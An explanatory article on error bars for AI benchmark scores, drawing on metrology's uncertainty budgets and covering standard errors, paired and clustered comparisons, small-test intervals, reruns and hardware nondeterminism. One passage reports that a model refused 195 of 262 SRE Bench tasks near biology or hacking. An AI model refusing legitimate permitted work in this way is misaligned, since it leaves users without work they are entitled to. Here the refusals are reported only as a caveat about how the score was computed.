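# Error bars on AI benchmark scores, compared with measurement uncertainty in metrology

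## Why does a benchmark score need an error bar?

A benchmark, or eval, measures an AI model with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and leaderboards use them to rank models, but the scores are often given as single numbers. An error bar is a range around the score that shows how much it could have changed if parts of the test had gone differently. Metrology, the science of measurement, has had an international guide to stating such ranges since the 1990s.

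In September 2026, OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, which tests whether a model can plan and run a scientific investigation from a computer's command line. The score would probably have been different if the benchmark had contained other tasks, or if the model had attempted the same tasks again, since its answers involve some chance. It would probably also have changed if OpenAI had worded the instructions differently, used another grader, or trained the model again from another random starting point, which could have produced a slightly different model. The score alone doesn't show how large any of these changes would have been.

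A model's score sometimes changes a lot with the test setup. OpenAI reports in a footnote that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a test of software exploits that cut it off after 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 63% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99% with another, according to the ARC Prize statement quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

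### One error bar, worked out

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and gets 80% of them right. The standard error is the standard deviation this score would have across repeated new samples of 400 similar questions. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, the answers have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. Dividing that by $\sqrt{400} = 20$ gives a standard error of 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

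For a sample this large, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 76.1% to 83.9%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, but nobody can tell from the data whether this particular one does. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

Evan Miller's 2024 paper on evals extends this arithmetic to related items and to comparisons between models. The 2 points from the simple version cover chance in which questions were chosen and any chance in the model's one answer to each. They leave out variation from the prompt, the grader and the training run, because all 400 answers came from the same prompt, grader and trained model.

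### What metrologists mean by uncertainty

Metrologists also once disagreed about how to report measurement uncertainty. In 1977 the field's highest authority, the International Committee for Weights and Measures, asked for a common approach. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted an accepted procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. A working group settled the outline in 1980, and the detailed rules became the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) published the 2008 edition, *Evaluation of measurement data*, which keeps the 1995 text with minor corrections.

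JCGM requires a statement of quality for any measurement of a physical quantity, because without one, nobody can compare results with each other or with a specification. *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, part of a shorter guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise treats a result as complete only if it includes a quantitative statement of its uncertainty.

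Before taking a reading, the measurer specifies the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is specific enough for a measurement to the nearest millimetre. A measurement to the nearest micrometre also requires specifying the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length depends on them. Any vagueness left in the definition is a source of uncertainty and should be included in the total.

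In metrology, error is the difference between a result and the true value, so it can't be known exactly because the true value is unknown. Uncertainty is a number that describes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". A result with a large uncertainty can still be very close to the true value.

Some effects push every reading in the same direction, so averaging repeated readings does not remove them. For example, a voltmeter slightly disturbs the circuit it is connected to. JCGM expects the measurer to look for such systematic effects, correct the result for the significant ones, and include the uncertainty of each correction in the result's uncertainty. The calculation cannot account for an unrecognised effect, though the effect still adds to the error.

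Each remaining source of uncertainty then needs a number. A Type A evaluation gets it from statistics on repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation gets it by any other means. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) lists calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications, earlier data and expert judgement as sources for Type B. JCGM warns against treating Type A as "random" and Type B as "systematic". The same uncertainty can be random in one measurement and systematic in the next. For example, scatter in one laboratory's calibration of a ruler becomes a fixed offset for everyone who later uses that ruler.

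Either way, the measurer expresses each component as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. If the components are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, after weighting each by how strongly it affects the result:

$$u_c = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

Correlated components need extra terms. The uncertainty budget is the table that lists every recognised source, its size and the combined total.

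### A budget for a 50 mm block

JCGM gives a teaching example, with simplified numbers, of measuring an end gauge, which is a block nominally 50 mm long used as a length reference. A technician compares the gauge with a standard block whose certified length is 50.000623 mm at 20 °C. Over five readings, the gauge is on average 215 nanometres longer than the standard, so its length is 50.000838 mm. NIST gives the uncertainty budget for that result as follows.

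| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (nm) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the standard block | 25 | B |
| Repeated readings of the difference | 5.8 | A |
| Random effects in the comparator | 3.9 | A |
| Systematic effects in the comparator | 6.7 | B |
| Thermal expansion of the standard | 1.7 | B |
| Mean temperature of the test bed | 5.8 | A |
| Cyclic variation of room temperature | 10.2 | B |
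| Difference in the blocks' expansion coefficients | 2.9 | B |
| Difference in the blocks' temperatures | 16.6 | B |
| **Combined** | **34** | |

The biggest entry comes from the standard's certificate, which gives an uncertainty of 75 nm with a coverage factor of 3 (a multiplier that widens a standard uncertainty into an interval). Dividing 75 nm by 3 gives a standard uncertainty of 25 nm. The next biggest entry rests on a judgement about the temperature difference between the two blocks, which nobody measured. JCGM assumes that the difference lies between −0.05 °C and 0.05 °C, with every value equally likely. The standard deviation of this flat distribution is its half-width divided by $\sqrt{3}$, or 0.029 °C. Multiplying that by the block's length and its expansion coefficient gives 16.6 nm.

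The repeated readings contribute 5.8 nm. A technician who reported only the standard error of the mean of the five readings would therefore report about a sixth of the full uncertainty. All three Type A entries together come to about 9 nm. Even an unlimited number of readings would reduce the total only from 33.8 nm to 33.3 nm.

### Benchmarks as instruments

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) applied this way of thinking to AI in *Metrology for AI*. They argued that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and that its users should state its precision (how much repeated measurements of the same thing vary) and its resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). They were particularly concerned with benchmarks whose reference answers come from human raters.

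The test case was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by at least thirteen people. An AI system rates the same pairs, and its score is the rank correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 means an identical ordering. The human ratings were very noisy. For "precedent" and "antecedent", one rater gave 9.5 and another 0. Across all pairs, the standard deviation among raters averaged 1.7 points.

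To estimate resolution, the researchers showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar. When the pairs' original average ratings differed by less than 1.8 points, there was more than a 5% chance that people could not tell which. About 46% of the differences between pairs in WS353 are smaller than that, so much of the ranking that systems have to reproduce is unreliable.

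Welty and colleagues then took four systems with published scores of 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. They rescored each system against one rater at a time, which gave average correlations between 0.498 and 0.562, with standard deviations between 0.108 and 0.127. Pairwise t-tests produced p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, all above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal. They concluded that WS353 is too imprecise to distinguish the four systems.

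That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. All four sets of scores relied on the same raters, but the test treated the sets as if they came from unrelated people. A rater with eccentric opinions will probably agree poorly with every system. Comparing two systems rater by rater removes this shared variation, which otherwise makes a real difference harder to detect. The published scores also used the average of all the raters, which is much steadier than any single rater, so the spread across single raters overstates the noise in those scores. The high p-values are therefore compatible with either no difference or a real difference that this test was not sensitive enough to detect.

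In a second check, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers scored the systems on the distances between word pairs instead of on their ranks. The top two systems changed places, with the one that had scored 0.810 moving ahead of the one that had scored 0.841. The researchers also expected the four systems to look more alike once they removed the distances too small for WS353 to resolve, but reported that this did not happen. The evidence that the systems are indistinguishable is therefore mixed, but the original comparison still needed a statement of precision. Without one, readers could not judge whether a difference of 0.03 was large.

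### What developers and leaderboards print now

The practice has spread in the seven years since, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes adoption as uneven. Releases and leaderboards from autumn 2026 fit that description.

OpenAI published forty rows of scores for GPT-6 Astra without error bars. On LifeSciBench, Astra scored 60.3% and its predecessor 59.9%, and a reader cannot tell whether that gap is more than noise. Another row is based on only 20 software vulnerabilities, so Astra's 39.0% there could have a standard error of up to about 11 points by the arithmetic above, though its lead over the older model is large enough that this hardly matters. Each score is also the model's highest across effort settings. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be above what the same setting would score on a new run, so reporting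 only the highest raises the scores and hides their spread.

According to the software vendor Vellum, Anthropic's September table for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench Science, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. OpenAI's table lists the same 52.6% without a standard error. The older Fable 5 has 24.7% in one table and 21.4% in the other, a gap of 3.3 points, which is smaller than one standard error. The ± in Anthropic's table is one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, or roughly 7 to 9 points either side of the score.

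Averaging over repeated attempts is another partial remedy. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports that Anthropic averaged most coding scores in its June system card (the technical document for a model) over five trials, but took rivals' scores from their own publications without re-running the tests. Averaging five trials reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks or from differences between companies' set-ups.

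Independent leaderboards are as inconsistent as developers about reporting error bars. Artificial Analysis' model summary, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), lists a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index with no error bar. The AA-3D leaderboard, which rates models on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes, gives 95% confidence intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports intervals of 1,246 to 1,297 for the leader and 1,176 to 1,232 for the runner-up. A few months earlier, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave a margin of about 6 points either side of every score on a software benchmark. Given those margins, the 20-point lead looks solid, but the order of the next four models, which all scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, does not.

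The ± on a benchmark score needs a label. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, gives a ± for 29 of 32 benchmark scores, with no explanation beside them of what the ± covers. One entry reads 63.33% ± 0.00. The 0.00 cannot be a standard error over questions, because that would be well above zero for a score like this on any test of ordinary size.

The same model, Fable 5.1, scores 22.90% ± 2.60 on SRE Bench. It refuses many tasks close to biology or hacking, so Vals AI let two other Claude models take over when it refused, which happened on 195 of the 262 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score to 10.69%, a drop more than four times the printed ±.

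## How is the error bar calculated, and when is one model better than another?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted standard formulas from experimental statistics to AI benchmarks. An invented example shows what each formula does. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 645 | 75 | 720 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 235 | 280 |
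| **Total** | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Model A scores 72.0% and model B scores 69.0%. Whether A's 3-point lead is distinguishable from noise depends on how the analyst treats the items, and the conclusion changes twice in the analysis below.

### The standard error of one score

Miller treats the items as a random sample from a super-population, an imagined, infinite set of similar questions. The benchmark score $\bar{s}$ estimates the model's average score over that whole set. In practice, people write or collect benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random, so the error bar covers only other questions that the same process might have produced.

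The model's score on item $i$ has two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that item over many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the chance in a single attempt, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Over $n$ independent items, the variance of the benchmark score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects differences in difficulty between items. Adding items shrinks both its contribution to the error bar and the contribution from randomness in the model's answers, but repeating attempts at each item shrinks only the second.

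With one answer per item, the analyst can estimate the total from the spread of the scores:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

For items scored right or wrong, this reduces to the formula used earlier for 400 questions, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, which gives standard errors of 1.42 points for A and 1.46 for B. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Miller noticed that the Llama 3 report used the right-or-wrong formula even for scores with partial credit, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

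### Accuracy on the test, or on questions like it

An evaluator may care only about the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy", which corresponds to Miller's super-population average.

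The simple standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes the variation in difficulty between items. Every rerun of a fixed benchmark uses the same items, so only randomness in the model's answers can change the score. If model A always gave the same answers, it would score 72.0% every time, and its error bar should be zero instead of 1.42 points. The simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy, where the error bar should include this variation because another 1,000 items could be harder or easier.

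NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model is reliably better on the test itself, but there isn't good evidence that it would be better on other questions of the same kind.

Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, in many cases with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the mixed models make extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, so they can be trusted only as far as those assumptions fit the data.

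The method also shows where the variation comes from. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies, had the same average score of about 83%. AI models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their scores varied more between questions. By Miller's variance formula, adding questions would therefore narrow the error bar most on the table task, while repeated attempts would help more on the fallacy task.

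### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation clearly fails when a benchmark is small and the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 29 of 30 items right, the usual interval is 96.7% ± 6.4 points, which extends to 103%. If it gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero, as though the result were certain.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true accuracy under which the observed score would be unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. For 29 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4%.

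Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual intervals by simulation. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 test results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed items thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

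Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals both performed well even on the small tests. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that every accuracy is equally likely, and updates it with the results. For 29 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 83.3% to 99.2%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single score. They recommend Bayesian methods for comparing models on small tests, for tests whose questions are related, and for metrics that are not simple averages, such as F1 (a combination of precision and recall).

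Some of these simulations favour the Bayesian methods. In the simulations with related questions, the Bayesian calculation assumed the same statistical model that had generated the data, and an evaluator with real data cannot count on such a match. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of true accuracies, Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

Miller's formula requires a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands, so their disagreement is narrower than it sounds. They decline to give a cut-off. For model A's score of 720 out of 1,000, the Wilson and usual intervals agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

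### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average score within each group, or cluster, $c$ before squaring them:

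$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

If the scores on a group's items tend to be all above average or all below it, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single item.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with standard errors in points:

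| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, the simple error bar is about a third as wide as it should be, because the 9,622 questions come in groups and give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, where the groups are small, correcting for this grouping makes little difference.

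When all groups have the same size $m$, a shortcut is to multiply the simple standard error by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this formula against real results. GSM-Symbolic makes school maths problems by filling templates with different details. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so a second variant added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04.

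The shortcut predicted that concentrating the maths problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. The shortcut assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas Qiu drew from a small pool. A version that accounted for the small pool predicted 3.49.

Clustered methods are less reliable when a test has few groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test. When Qiu resampled whole groups to build 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Widening the simple interval using the correlation from earlier evaluations raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores.

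### Comparing two models on the same items

The simplest test of A's lead treats the two scores as independent and combines their standard errors:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{1.42^2 + 1.46^2} = 2.04 \text{ points}$$

Dividing the 3-point lead by 2.04 gives a z-score of 1.47. A difference is conventionally significant at the 5% level if its z-score is above 1.96, so by this test A's lead could easily be noise.

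But A and B answered the same items, and an unlucky draw of hard items would lower both scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models' scores on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

In the example, $d_i$ is +1 on the 75 items that only A got right, −1 on the 45 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 880. The variance is $0.12 - 0.03^2 = 0.1191$, which gives a standard error of 1.09 points and a z-score of 2.75, so A's lead is now significant.

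The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the models' scores correlate across items (0.71 here). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that a paired test can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired test can. Readers cannot calculate the paired comparison from two published scores, so Miller asks developers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

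Now suppose the 1,000 items come in groups of four, and the differences $d_i$ within a group correlate at 0.4. The shortcut multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.4} = 1.48$, and the lead is no longer significant:

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | z-score | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.04 | 1.47 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| Paired | 1.09 | 2.75 | 0.9 to 5.1 |
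| Paired and clustered | 1.62 | 1.85 | −0.2 to 6.2 |

The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' scores, not between the scores themselves. A passage that suits A better than B increases this correlation, but one that is equally hard for both adds nothing to it. Even with a z-score of 1.85, the best estimate of A's lead is still 3 points, and most of the interval is above zero.

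### How many items are enough?

Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of independent items that a paired comparison needs in order to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = V\left(\frac{z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B} + \omega^2$$

$V$ is the total variance of the difference on one item. It includes $\omega^2$, the variance across items of the difference between the models' long-run average scores. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the average variances due to chance in each model's answers, and $K$ is the number of answers per item. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

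Miller works through an example in which the models' answers don't vary randomly and $\omega^2 = 1/9$. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, which is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. Miller mistakenly derives 1/9 from question scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between models. Those inputs give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9.

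Assuming that the models' answers involve no randomness has a larger effect. Elsewhere Miller uses an answer variance of 1/6 per model, which would raise the required number of items from 969 to about 3,900 with one answer per item. The invented example is near the low end of this range because A and B agree so often. With a total variance of 0.1191, it needs 1,039 independent items, or about 2,300 if the items come in the correlated groups of four.

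### How many published gaps are within the noise?

Audits from 2026 give very different answers, partly because they use different tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five small open models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 40 pairwise gaps, 11 were "unresolved", including all seven gaps of 2 points or less but none above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved.

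"Unresolved" here means a z-score below 2.80, the level at which the benchmark has enough items to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. This threshold is stricter than the one for significance, so A's paired lead in the invented example, with a z-score of 2.75, would be significant but unresolved.

When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the count rose to six of nine. That correction is right for a claim about subjects in general, but it is too large for a claim about this particular mix. Qiu found a similar effect on the maths benchmark MATH-500, where simple intervals were far too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, but not when the mix was held fixed.

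Testing many pairs of models can also produce false positives, since about one in twenty comparisons between equal models will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question knowledge test, from the Llama 3 report. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, though all three would have been without the correction. Chandrahas had only total scores and so used an unpaired test, which probably overstates the number of doubtful gaps, though it also ignores any clustering.

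A benchmark doesn't always need to be large to tell models apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used paired differences on about 160 tasks and found 34 of 36 gaps between models significant after correction. The other two gaps, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were both between models next to each other in the ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, could distinguish only 18% of such neighbouring pairs on summarization and 5% on question answering. Its ranking gives every dataset equal weight, including one with 40 samples. On the larger public datasets alone, it could distinguish 26% and 24%.

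Two other studies examined whether a model's lead holds across the parts of a benchmark, which is a separate question from sampling error. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten leaderboards and found that more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of three checks: whether the lead was large relative to its variation across tasks, whether the leader won on most tasks, and whether the order stayed the same when a few tasks were removed. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects.

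Ranking also inflates the winning score, as reporting only the best of several effort settings does. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks, re-ranking the models, and measuring how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the full benchmark. To check the method, they picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

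Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, it was 0.9 points for the two leaders, which tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues used 80% intervals for each entry's rank and placed 13 of the 173 entries in a top tier whose order could not be determined from the data. With 99% intervals, the tier grew to 29 entries.

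The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because the 0.9-point figure applies to the leaders in a February 2026 snapshot, and luck on the same tasks probably inflated the earlier records too, so some of the inflation cancels when one record replaces another. A paired comparison of each new leader with the one it displaced would test this more directly.

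## How much does a score change when the test or the training is repeated?

Researchers can check a benchmark score by repetition in two ways. They can give the same model the same items again, which shows how much its answers vary by chance. They can also train the model again with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values) and test the new version. Many groups have rerun tests, but retraining a large model is very expensive, so most measurements of how scores vary with the seed come from small models.

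### What extra answers buy

Averaging $K$ answers to each item divides the answer-sampling term in the previous section's variance formula by $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$, so with one answer per item, answer sampling accounts for two thirds of the variance.

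| Answers per item | Variance × number of items | Fall in variance | Error bar narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 18% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 29% |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 33% |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 42% |

Repetition helps more when comparing two models. A paired comparison cancels much of the variation in difficulty but none of the chance in the answers, so that chance makes up more of what remains. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would only bring it down to 6.6. (With the corrected variance of 1/12 from the previous section, the first two figures would be 12.9 and 6.8.)

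If a multiple-choice question asks for a single letter, the evaluator can avoid reruns by using the model's probability for the right letter as the score. This probability is $x_i$ itself, so it doesn't vary with the answer the model happens to sample. This method fails when the model reasons at length first, because the final letter then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce the randomness in its answers, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. In the evenly spread case, if the questions are true-or-false, temperature zero turns every chance of success above a half into a certain success and every chance below a half into a certain failure. The answer-sampling variance falls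 from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per item is still 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to the same item can't reduce it.

Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it averages 66.7% at normal temperature. Three quarters of those chances are above a half, so it scores 75% at temperature zero.

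*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When models were compared at temperature 0.2, most of the noise came from the choice of questions. At temperature 0.8, most of it came from answer sampling, but the total noise was about the same.

### How much reruns help on real tests

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran each of 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, at temperature 0.3 for most of them. Unlimited reruns would narrow the error bar by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the most variable one. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out. Reruns would help more on tests with more problems of medium difficulty, or at higher temperatures.

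In the same study, treating the five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99. The remedy is to average each problem's runs first and then calculate the standard error across problems. With intervals that accounted for the grouping of runs by problem, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were unresolved.

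*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes a much stronger case for repetition. In its paired comparisons across many benchmarks, answer sampling usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need a gap of about 11 points to differ significantly in an unpaired test, or 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

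I think these findings are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to the error bar on a single model's score, which includes the full effect of differences in difficulty.

 

Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new, verified problem costs more than generating about 3.5 answers. Two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source.

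### Small mathematics tests

Scores vary most between runs on very small tests. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. In their main results, which use ten runs per model on AIME, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, so the 15-point figure may be the full spread between runs rather than a standard deviation.

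One of the baselines tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that score, the simple formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one run, which covers both answer sampling and the choice of questions. Answer sampling therefore accounts for only about a third of the variance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, but ten runs would still leave a standard error of about 7 points when the score is used to estimate performance on similar problems.

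Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had built from this baseline with reinforcement learning (training by reward). The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, and the team found no significant improvement over the baseline. Of the models built this way, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024.

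Some of the other verdicts are less well supported. STILL-3 scored 34.7%, 6 points above the baseline, and the paper also counts this lead as not significant. But both scores are averages of ten runs, which vary much less than single runs. By the usual formula for comparing two such averages, the lead is about 2.6 standard errors, which is significant for these 30 problems before any correction for testing many models. On AIME 2025, the lead was only 1.7 points, so there is little evidence that it carries over to new problems.

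A score can change noticeably between evaluations even when it averages several answers per problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% from three evaluations of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, each averaging eight answers per problem. When averaged over four competitions, the scores from the same three evaluations differed by at most 1.3 points.

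### Hardware and agents

Even at temperature zero, a model may not give the same answer twice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can differ between machines. When two candidate words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (how many questions the machine handles together). With 16-bit numbers (BF16), the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points on AIME 2024. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 points for the same model across runs with random sampling,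 so temperature zero does not guarantee a more stable score.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several runs. Hardware probably explains only part of this. If each cluster's score averages ten runs, random sampling of answers alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores.

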